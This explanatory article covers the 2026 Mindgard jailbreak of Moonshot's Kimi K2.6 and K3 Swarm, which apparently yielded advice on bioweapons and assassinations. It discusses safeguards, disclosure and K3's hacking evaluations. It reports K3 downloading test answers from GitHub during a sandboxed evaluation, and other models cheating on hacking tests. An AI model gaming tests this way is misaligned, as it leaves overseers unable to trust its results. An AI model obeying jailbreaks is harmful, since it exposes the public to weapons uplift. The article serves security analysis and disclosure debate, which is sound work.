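# The 2026 jailbreak of Moonshot's Kimi models

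## What are Kimi, open-weight models and jailbreaks?

In July 2026 the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two AI systems made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The systems' safeguards should have prevented this. Mindgard published its findings on September 12. The case became widely known at the end of that month, when Moonshot was conducting an internal review, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

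### Moonshot AI and its models

Moonshot AI is an AI developer in Beijing. Its backers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found*. Its founder, Zhilin Yang, presented an earlier model in a video included in TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.5 with swarm of 100 parallel agents* (2026). Kimi is the name of both the company's chat app and the language models behind it. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

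Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and has updated the family every few months since, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. K2.5 followed on January 27, 2026, and K2.6 on April 20. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K2.5 and K2.6 each became, in turn, the leading model with downloadable weights. K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes in one step. Moonshot's data sheet, *Kimi K2.6*, recommends the model for long programming jobs and for background work that runs unsupervised around the clock.

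Kimi K3 is almost three times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI models. At first people could use K3 only as a service. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by July 27 and conceded that K3 still trailed the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that the weights went up on July 27 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that model's hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

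"K3 Swarm" is K3 running in a particular mode, though the Kimi app lists it in the menu where users switch between models. Moonshot AI's help page, *Agent Swarm*, explains that Agent Swarm runs a model as many coordinated agents, and that the version powered by K3 is called K3 Swarm. A coordinating agent splits a task into parts, starts up to 300 sub-agents that work on the parts at the same time, and directs them as they go. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and passes only its main conclusions back to the coordinator. Moonshot AI's data sheet for K3's weights, *Kimi K3*, lists no separate Swarm model.

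Mindgard tested K3 Swarm, a service that Moonshot itself operates for paying members through Kimi's website or app. The public could not download K3 for most of July. Its weights became available on the same day that Mindgard sent Moonshot its first warning.

### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter. A hosted model stays on a company's computers, and people use it through the company's app or programming interface. Many models are both, including K2.6 and K3, which people can use through the Kimi app or download and run without further contact with Moonshot.

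People often call such models "open source", as Moonshot does in its data sheet for K2.6. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight", because most releases leave out the training data and the code used to train the model. Moonshot, for example, has not disclosed what it trained K2.6 on. The company switched to "open-weight" for K3, which also has a stricter licence than K2.6. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that under this licence a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

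Publishing a model's weights lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises and lets academics study the inside of a model they could never afford to build. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims more easily than when they can only send questions to a company's server. Tse and colleagues set out these benefits at length in a framework written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI has a stake in these benefits because it releases open-weight models, which makes the framework's concessions on risk more telling. Tse and colleagues accept that users can strip out safeguards, that the developer loses sight of what people do with the model, and that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out.

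### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and developers of leading hosted models usually combine several. The one built into the model itself is refusal training. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes the learned tendency to refuse.

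A company that hosts its model can add filters, which are separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. The company can also monitor accounts. Because every request passes through its computers, it can find out who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and block people who break its rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards so that someone who gets past one still has to get past the next.

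Much of the protection against misuse can lie outside the model. When UK AISI and CAISI measured hacking ability in July, they tested versions of the American models without the system-level safeguards that surround the public ones, to find out what the models could do at full strength. The developers could give these versions to the two government bodies and keep the safeguards on for everyone else. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can decide whether to run it with such safeguards.

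*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost, and the table is based on its account.

| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Built into the model | Still there at first, but the user can train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
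| Account monitoring | The developer can detect misuse and block accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Repair or withdrawal | One change reaches every user | Existing copies stay as they are |

The middle column shows what a developer can do. Moonshot's launch post and data sheet for K3 do not specify which filters or monitoring the company applies to its own service.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

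Refusal training, the one layer that a downloaded copy keeps, is also fragile. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models that people have altered in one particular way so that they no longer refuse, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many of these models may be small or rarely used. But many people can use a single altered copy, because whoever makes it can share it. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which further training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

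Hardware is a real obstacle for the largest models. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing for AI. Tse and colleagues conclude that at this size the risk from altered models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That seems right for anyone who wants to retrain K3, but people who only want to use it away from Moonshot's supervision can rent access from other companies. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each provider can choose how to filter and monitor use, and Moonshot's account monitoring does not cover other companies' customers.

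### What a jailbreak is, and why refusal training can fail

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give answers it was trained or set up to refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so unlike the alterations just described, it doesn't require a copy of the model. Anyone who can type a message to a model can attempt a jailbreak, and Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models can be vulnerable.

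Mindgard therefore did not need Kimi's weights to get its result, and in K3 Swarm's case it was using a service that Moonshot could have protected with every layer in the table. The models' openness matters more for what can happen afterwards, because Moonshot can fix its own service but not the copies of K2.6 and K3 on other people's machines.

Refusal training can fail because it teaches a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text that include chemistry, biology and accounts of past crimes. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds to requests that resemble the examples it has seen, but no set of examples can cover every way of phrasing a request. The earlier knowledge stays in the weights, and Casper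 and colleagues write that it is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A jailbreak is an input for which the tendency to refuse is too weak, so the model draws on that knowledge to respond.

Developers have made limited progress against this. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update to the same review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The number of attempts matters. If a model has a 93 percent chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it refuses all ten is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48 percent, so the attacker succeeds at least once slightly more often than not. Real attackers do better than this calculation suggests because they learn from each refusal.

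Discussions of jailbreaks often use two different measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines in a given test. The attack success rate is the share that it answers when someone is trying to defeat its safeguards. A model can have a high refusal rate, especially if the test uses plainly worded requests, and still have a high attack success rate.

Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has nothing to bring out. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which it did not work. Filtering seems to work best when developers leave out a whole scientific field, but that also removes useful knowledge. When it works, it has an advantage over the other safeguards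 for an open-weight model, because a user who downloads the weights cannot simply switch it off.

### Mindgard

Deliberately searching for such weaknesses by attacking a system is called red-teaming. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and a small industry, which includes Mindgard, does it for paying customers. Peter Garraghan, now Mindgard's chief science officer, founded the firm in 2022 based on research at Lancaster University in northern England. James Brear is its chief executive. Mindgard says on its website, *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, that it has publicly disclosed more than 150 AI vulnerabilities.

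Garraghan is also a professor at Lancaster University, which announced in *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* that Mindgard had raised $30 million from investors. The university said that users of Mindgard's product include banks, drug companies and chip makers, and that the firm had made front-page headlines by finding faults in ChatGPT and in two AI programming tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity.

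Mindgard benefits financially from those headlines because it sells testing and protection for AI systems, and each well-publicised jailbreak of a famous model gives companies a reason to buy them. It also chooses which of its results to publish and how to describe them. This doesn't make the Kimi findings false, and a security firm would damage its own business by publishing a result its rivals could easily refute. But it is a reason to give Mindgard's description of how bad the answers were less weight than the answers themselves, to the extent that outsiders can examine them.

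## What did Mindgard get the two Kimi models to say?

Both models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. News reports agree on this, but they quote Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, rather than the models, so the public knows very little about what Kimi wrote beyond the subjects it covered.

### The harmful subjects

The outlets describe the answers differently. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* calls them "advice". וולמן (2026) wrote in *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that the researchers persuaded the models to teach them how to make biological weapons. *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, goes further and says the models gave detailed instructions. Advice on an assassination could be a few general remarks or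 a plan someone could follow, and the stronger wording seems to be the outlets' own. "Advice" is the safer word until someone outside Mindgard describes the answers.

The news reports all trace back to Mindgard, so they don't independently confirm its findings. The bdnews24.com article credits the BBC, and וולמן also takes Garraghan's remarks from the BBC. Moonshot's response is better evidence. According to וולמן, the company criticised Mindgard for making the findings public but did not reject them. Moonshot had good reason to deny a false claim, and it was well placed to check because it runs the K3 Swarm service itself.

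Garraghan gave a longer list to the American broadcaster Fox News. According to Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026), Kimi could also be manipulated into giving information on:

- planning terrorist attacks using real-time data
- making sarin, a nerve agent
- developing malware
- taking down aircraft.

Fox News refers only to Moonshot's "Kimi model", so it is unclear whether K2.6, K3 Swarm or both gave this information, or whether all of it came from the July tests.

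The mention of real-time data suggests that Mindgard connected the model to a search engine or some other live source, since a language model can otherwise draw only on its training and the text it is given. If Kimi did use current information to plan attacks, it could look up harmful details as well as recall them, so keeping dangerous material out of the training data would give less protection.

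### How a jailbroken Kimi behaved

The bdnews24.com article also quotes Garraghan as saying that a jailbroken Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful subjects and that it was "inventive and creative" about it. וולמן quotes a fuller version in Hebrew, in which Garraghan adds that once the jailbreak works, the model is open to any task. These remarks don't separate three behaviours that would point to different faults in the safeguards: freely offering harmful recommendations, being inventive about them, and accepting any task.

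A model that answers one forbidden question has a gap in its refusal training, and any filters around it have missed both the request and the answer. The gap may be narrow, since the model might refuse the same question in any other wording. A developer who knows the input can train the model on similar ones or adjust a filter. The reports support the claim that both K2.6 and K3 Swarm answered a forbidden question.

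A model that stays unguarded for the rest of the conversation is a more serious problem, because the attacker has to succeed only once. A language model processes the conversation so far each time it replies, so whatever weakened its refusals is usually still in its input when the next question arrives, along with the harmful answers it has already given. Earlier messages therefore affect how a model with this fault responds to each request, and a test that asks every question in a new conversation would not reveal the problem.

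A separate filter should be harder to get around, since it can check each answer without reading the rest of the conversation. If K3 Swarm really accepted any task on Moonshot's own service, the company either had no filter for these subjects or had one that repeatedly failed.

When a model offers new harmful ideas, its user needs to know less about the subject, because they may not have to work out what to ask. A filter that checks only requests would also miss these ideas, because they first appear in the answer.

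Fox News linked the findings to worries about AI models that conceal their capabilities or behave in ways their developers did not intend. But a model could suggest crimes because it was trained to be helpful, rather than out of malice. Helpful assistants suggest next steps, so a person who asks for a recipe may also get ideas for dessert. If refusals stop working, the same habit can carry over to weapons. Garraghan told Fox News that Mindgard had seen these problems in American models too and called them "a fundamental flaw in the technology". This fits an explanation based on helpfulness training better than one based on some peculiarity of Kimi.

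"Freely offer up" could mean that the models listed more ideas when asked for them, or that they brought up unrelated crimes without any encouragement. Monitor reports that the models proposed further dangerous content on their own, which suggests the second reading, but this may be a loose paraphrase of Garraghan. A short extract with the dangerous parts blacked out would show which reading is right, because it would include what the researchers had just typed.

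All three behaviours are harder to explain in K3 Swarm, because each sub-agent receives only part of the task, and that part can look harmless even when the whole is not. A sub-agent may not receive the jailbreak. If K3 Swarm gives harmful advice, the coordinator may have written it alone, the sub-agents may also have stopped refusing, or no sub-agent may have received anything it would recognise as harmful. In the last case, better refusal training for each agent would not help much, and Moonshot would need to check the combined result. The news reports do not identify which agents produced the advice.

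### What a reader would need to judge the finding

Mindgard's basic claim is that Kimi's safeguards can be bypassed, and one success is enough to prove it. Claims about how easily the safeguards fail, or how dangerous the answers are, need more evidence.

| Information | What it would show | What the news reports state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How much persistence the jailbreak takes | No figure |
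| Success rate | How reliably it works | No figure |
| Model settings | Whether other users would get similar answers | No details beyond the names of the models |
| Hosted or downloaded copy | Which safeguards failed | Not stated directly, but K3 Swarm is a hosted service |
| Expert checking | Whether the answers were accurate | No mention |
| Replication | Whether other testers get the same result | No mention |

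A few successes would be little evidence of how reliable the jailbreak is. If Mindgard's jailbreak had worked three times out of three, its true success rate could still be anywhere from just over a third to 100 percent. A jailbreak that works only 37 percent of the time would succeed on all three attempts in about one of every 20 sets of three (0.37 cubed is roughly 0.05).

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. Both companies could be right, because a model that refuses direct requests may still comply under attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this later model gave harmful help in response to 0.3 percent of direct requests and up to 99.4 percent under attack.

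Other tests have been reported more fully. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models. The prompts were based on a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and each was a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak. The trial measured something different from Mindgard's because it didn't try to defeat the safeguards, but it is clear what its numbers refer to. For jailbreaks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the attacker's effort into account. It compares four leading models, under identical conditions, by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

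Whoever runs a model can give it standing instructions, connect it to tools and change how random its answers are. Any of these settings can change whether the model refuses a request.

Where the model was running matters even more. A harmful answer from Moonshot's own service means that every safeguard there failed, while the same answer from a downloaded copy may mean only that refusal training failed. Mindgard must have tested K3 Swarm on Moonshot's service, and it probably tested K2.6 there too, because it warned that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers. That warning would make little sense for a copy running somewhere else.

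Mindgard specializes in computer security, but judging advice on biological weapons takes a biologist, because a fluent answer can contain errors that a layperson would never notice. The Combating Terrorism Center's commentary makes the same point with the phrase "confident nonsense carries no uplift", where uplift means how much closer a model's help brings someone to an outcome than they would get without it. Garraghan's word "creative" is therefore ambiguous, since a model that improvises on weapons may produce ideas that an expert would find alarming or ideas that would never work.

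The reports do not mention any other team repeating the result, and none of the other tests of Kimi replicates it. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability in July. Anzen Research (2026) published all the logs of its K3 safety audit in a public dataset, so anyone can check its work, but it began the audit before Mindgard had published anything to replicate. Struppek and colleagues tested a different model.

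### Why researchers withhold details

Researchers who find a jailbreak commonly keep its wording secret, because anyone who sees it can copy it and the answers it produces may be dangerous. The case for secrecy is stronger with open-weight models like K2.6, because a published jailbreak could keep working on existing copies for as long as people run them. According to וולמן, Garraghan defended going public partly on the grounds that Mindgard had not revealed key details of how it got past the safeguards.

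Mindgard does not always withhold details. In July 2026, the month of the Kimi tests, its *Cursor 0day* argued for full disclosure of an unfixed flaw in the programming tool Cursor. The two decisions are consistent if disclosure depends on who can use the information. People who know about a flaw in Cursor can protect themselves by changing how they use it or by giving it up. Nobody can protect themselves this way from a stranger who uses Kimi to plan an attack, so the details of a jailbreak would be more useful to attackers than to their possible victims.

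Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to take Mindgard's word for how bad the answers were. They can't tell how much skill and time the jailbreak takes, and they can't try the same input on a later version of Kimi to see whether Moonshot has fixed the problem.

But most of the information in the table is safe to publish, because the number of attempts, the success rate, the general settings and the qualifications of whoever checked the answers would not help anyone repeat the attack. Testers can also show the inputs and answers privately to a body such as UK AISI, which has already tested K3, and ask it to announce only whether it got the same result.

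## Could a jailbroken Kimi be used to launch cyberattacks?

In government tests, Kimi K3 attempted hacking tasks without a jailbreak, though it was far less skilled than the best American models. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, Mindgard believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers, connect to the internet, and attack others through the service. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack.

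### Why Kimi runs code

A language model only produces text. To build a spreadsheet or a website, it writes a program, and other software, called a harness, runs the program and returns the result to the model. The menu on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises Kimi as an "all-in-one agentic AI workspace" that makes slides, documents, spreadsheets and websites, so running code is part of what customers pay for.

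The amount of code can be large. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that K2.6 can make more than 4,000 tool calls (requests to run a program, search the web or use another outside tool) in a single task. The model can also work for over twelve hours without stopping, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*. Moonshot's employees could not check every step of every customer's task before it runs, so the company has to contain the code automatically.

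Users run code on Moonshot's computers every day with the company's permission. *I Audited an AI Chatbot's Sandbox Like a Black-Box Linux Machine*, by a developer who writes as Alex72-py, describes a six-hour examination of the computing environment behind Kimi 2.6 Instant, done without a jailbreak. Mindgard's claim is worrying only if a hacker's code can do something on those computers that Moonshot meant to prevent.

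### What a sandbox should confine

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain the code a model runs. It should keep that code away from the company's own systems and other customers' files, limit how much computing power the code can use, and control which outside computers it can contact.

Control over outgoing connections matters most for attacks on other people. If the sandbox blocks them, a malicious program has to break out before it can harm anyone outside. Otherwise, it can download attack tools, contact a victim's computer and send stolen data to the hacker. The victim would see the attack coming from Moonshot's internet address, and Moonshot would pay for the computing.

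Blocking every connection would make the assistant less useful, because programs often need to fetch data or software from the internet. A common compromise is to allow connections only to a short list of approved sites.

Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 showed how much internet access can matter. The institute deliberately gave AI models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, since the testers had allowed the connection.

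### How this differs from harmful text

Code can do harm as soon as it runs, whereas advice on a biological weapon does harm only if someone with the necessary materials and skill acts on it. A hacker may not need a model that knows much about hacking, because they could bring their own program and use Kimi only to run it.

The first victim could also be Moonshot, if the code reached the company's systems or used up its computing power. Organisations that had never used Kimi could be victims too, if the code attacked them over the internet.

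This problem is in one respect easier to deal with than harmful text, because Moonshot can tighten the sandbox or block outgoing connections for all its users at once. Those measures would work even if the jailbreak still did. Refusal training might stop Kimi from running an obviously malicious program, but a well-built sandbox should contain the program even if Kimi runs it.

A business that runs its own copy of K2.6 and connects it to its files and tools has to build its own sandbox. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises such organisations to give an AI agent as few permissions as possible, use passwords and keys that expire, monitor what the agent does, and decide in advance who can stop it.

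### Has anyone demonstrated the problem?

News reports don't make clear what Mindgard's claim means. The bdnews24.com article describes a launchpad for attacks, which would only require code inside the sandbox to have internet access. וולמן writes that "at least" K2.6 was affected and that hackers might take over computing resources, which sounds more like code escaping the sandbox. An escape would be much more serious because the code might then reach other customers' data.

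Neither article describes a demonstration of either version or a fix by Moonshot. Moonshot did not reject Mindgard's findings, but its reply also covered the jailbreaks, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence for this claim. In May, the pseudonymous elvec1o (2026) claimed in *Kimi Sandbox* that data could leave the sandbox behind Kimi's chat service, but that the barrier protecting the host machine held. That report is unconfirmed, but it is the closest thing to a public demonstration.

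Moonshot has published little that would help outsiders judge this risk. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry on an earlier Moonshot agent, found no public information on how the company contained the agent, no outside testing and no programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have had such measures without publishing them.

Mindgard could support its claim without harming anyone by having Kimi's sandbox contact a server Mindgard owns and showing the record of the connection to an independent expert. Moonshot could say whether it has changed its network rules since July.

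### The Frontier Security incident

A separate incident in August is easy to confuse with Mindgard's claim because it also involved Kimi, a sandbox and the internet. On August 6, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a test sandbox and onto the internet. Frontier was using software from UK AISI to test how well the model could defend computers. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration error had left outgoing connections open. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and downloaded the answers to the test instead of solving the problem.

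Frontier and UK AISI disagree about who was at fault. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that UK AISI called Frontier's claims inaccurate and irresponsible and said that users configure the software themselves. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access.

The software, Inspect, lets testers choose how isolated a model should be. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Inspect uses no sandbox unless the tester selects one, and that its optional sandbox blocks internet access by default. If so, a tester must have chosen or accepted a setting that left the connection open, though Frontier argues that the software should default to the strictest settings. Callahan's byline reads "Forkast mind", which suggests an AI writer, so these details deserve some caution.

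Both sides accept that the connection was open, so "escape" is too strong a word for what K3 did. Frontier's stronger point is that K3 used the connection when it should have solved the problem. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacks guardrails and is "a very good hacking model". But downloading a public file takes no hacking skill, and one incident can't show whether K3 cheats more often than other models.

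Other models cheat too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in UK AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of the tests. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites the same research to argue that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it will cheat. Frontier warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

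Frontier's better reason for singling out K3 was that anyone can download it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left test environments and hacked real companies, which K3 did not do, but those models were unreleased or had weakened safeguards.

K3 took a shortcut while working on its assigned task. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) describes this as jailbreaking, although nobody had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. Mindgard is concerned about a person deliberately taking control of K2.6 and using it against others. Frontier's test also ran outside Moonshot's service, so it isn't evidence of a weakness in Moonshot's own sandbox.

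### How good is K3 at hacking?

The best evidence comes from the joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on July 23. The government bodies used two main tests.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for progress, so it can get a moderate score without completing any attacks. The top level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target.

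The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, ending with data theft, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
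| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

The 76 percent figure, from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), is an average for unnamed models. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which UK AISI and CAISI considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. K2.6 had been available since April, so it presumably ranked below GLM-5.2. If hackers did take over K2.6, they might gain more from Moonshot's computers than from the model's own skill.

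K3 completed the whole attack sequence without human help in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average step reached is more informative because it uses all ten attempts. However, TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean that K3 did half the work.

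A low success rate would not necessarily put off an attacker, who could afford to try several times. At launch, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, so a full attempt at the simulated attack would cost at most $1,500.

Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one used in the tests. The testers gave K3 access to the network at the start and built in a route for an attack to follow. Nobody was defending the network, and K3 was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

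The assessment was also preliminary. The two bodies ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws, or carry out attacks, so a jailbreak may be unnecessary for this kind of misuse. The American models ran without the safeguards on their public versions, so for an ordinary attacker the practical difference between them and K3 may be smaller than the scores indicate.

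The gap in ability may not last either. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that a UK AISI analysis found open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones in hacking ability during 2026. A better harness, the software around a model, can also improve its results. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos model in finding software flaws. Moonshot's changes to K3.1 Pro don't affect existing copies of K3, and people who have a copy can build better harnesses for it.

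## How did Moonshot respond, and was Mindgard right to publish?

Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked it for comment in September, weeks after Mindgard's first email. It then began an internal review, but no result was public by early December 2026. Mindgard had good grounds for publishing. It had waited 47 days, two days longer than a well-known deadline for disclosing software flaws, and its founder says it withheld key details of the jailbreak. However, it seems to have made little effort to reach Moonshot by other routes.

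### From the first email to the review

Most of the dates in the table come from *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, which relies on Mindgard and the BBC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Mindgard finds that it can jailbreak K2.6 and K3 Swarm |
| July 27 | Mindgard emails Moonshot, and Moonshot releases K3's weights |
| About August 3 | Mindgard sends a reminder |
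| September 12 | Mindgard publishes its findings in a blog post |
| September, day not reported | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard |
| By September 30 | Moonshot is conducting an internal review |
| Early December | No outcome of the review is public |

The date in September when the BBC approached Moonshot is missing, and it matters. If it was after September 12, Moonshot had ignored Mindgard for the full 47 days. If it was earlier, the two companies may already have been talking when Mindgard published, and Moonshot would have more reason to complain.

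Mindgard says Moonshot didn't reply. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean anyone at Moonshot read the warning and decided to ignore it. Mindgard also heard nothing at first when it reported the flaw in Cursor in December 2025. According to Mindgard, Cursor's head of security eventually explained that an automated system had failed to process the report. Something similar may have happened at Moonshot, which had no public programme for reporting vulnerabilities in one of its earlier agents. That would make the silence less deliberate, but a company that offers a powerful model to the public still needs someone to read the reports it receives.

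### Moonshot's position

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard. In an email to Mindgard, it cited its models' "high refusal rate" in internal tests, but models with a high refusal rate in such tests can still fail under attack. Moonshot reportedly called outside criticism central to building better and safer AI, but objected to Mindgard's decision to make the weakness public.

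A company can welcome testing and still object to publication without contradicting itself, if it wants a chance to fix a fault before others hear about it. But Mindgard had offered Moonshot that chance in July. The news reports don't include Moonshot's reasons for thinking publication was wrong, or how much more time it wanted.

On October 1, וולמן wrote that Mindgard had yet to confirm that Moonshot's answers in the discussions satisfied its researchers.

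Moonshot has not published the scope of its review either. The company could try the jailbreak on its own service, find out which safeguards missed it, and check any records it keeps to see whether other customers had used it. It could also find out what happened to Mindgard's emails.

On October 24 Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to hacking from the training data for its next model, K3.1 Pro, and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. This policy is sensible because open weights can't be withdrawn after release, but it concerns hacking, so it doesn't address Mindgard's findings about biological weapons and assassinations.

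### Did Mindgard wait long enough?

Mindgard broadly followed coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a company privately about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Researchers usually set a deadline because a company could otherwise delay the fix indefinitely and leave its users exposed.

CERT/CC is an American organisation that passes researchers' reports of flaws to software makers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 45 days, after which it publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists, though it can move the date for flaws that are especially serious or hard to repair. The 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact the company, so a company can't gain time by not answering.

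July 27 to September 12 is 47 days, so Mindgard met CERT/CC's 45-day standard with two days to spare.

Other organisations allowed much longer at the time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave companies 90 days. So did Anthropic, which uses its AI models to find flaws in other organisations' software. Both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026; Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The table applies each deadline to Mindgard's email of July 27.

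| Policy | Time allowed | Resulting date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | September 10 |
| Project Zero and Anthropic, when Mindgard published | 90 days | October 25 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | August 26 or September 10 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days | September 25 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | August 26 |

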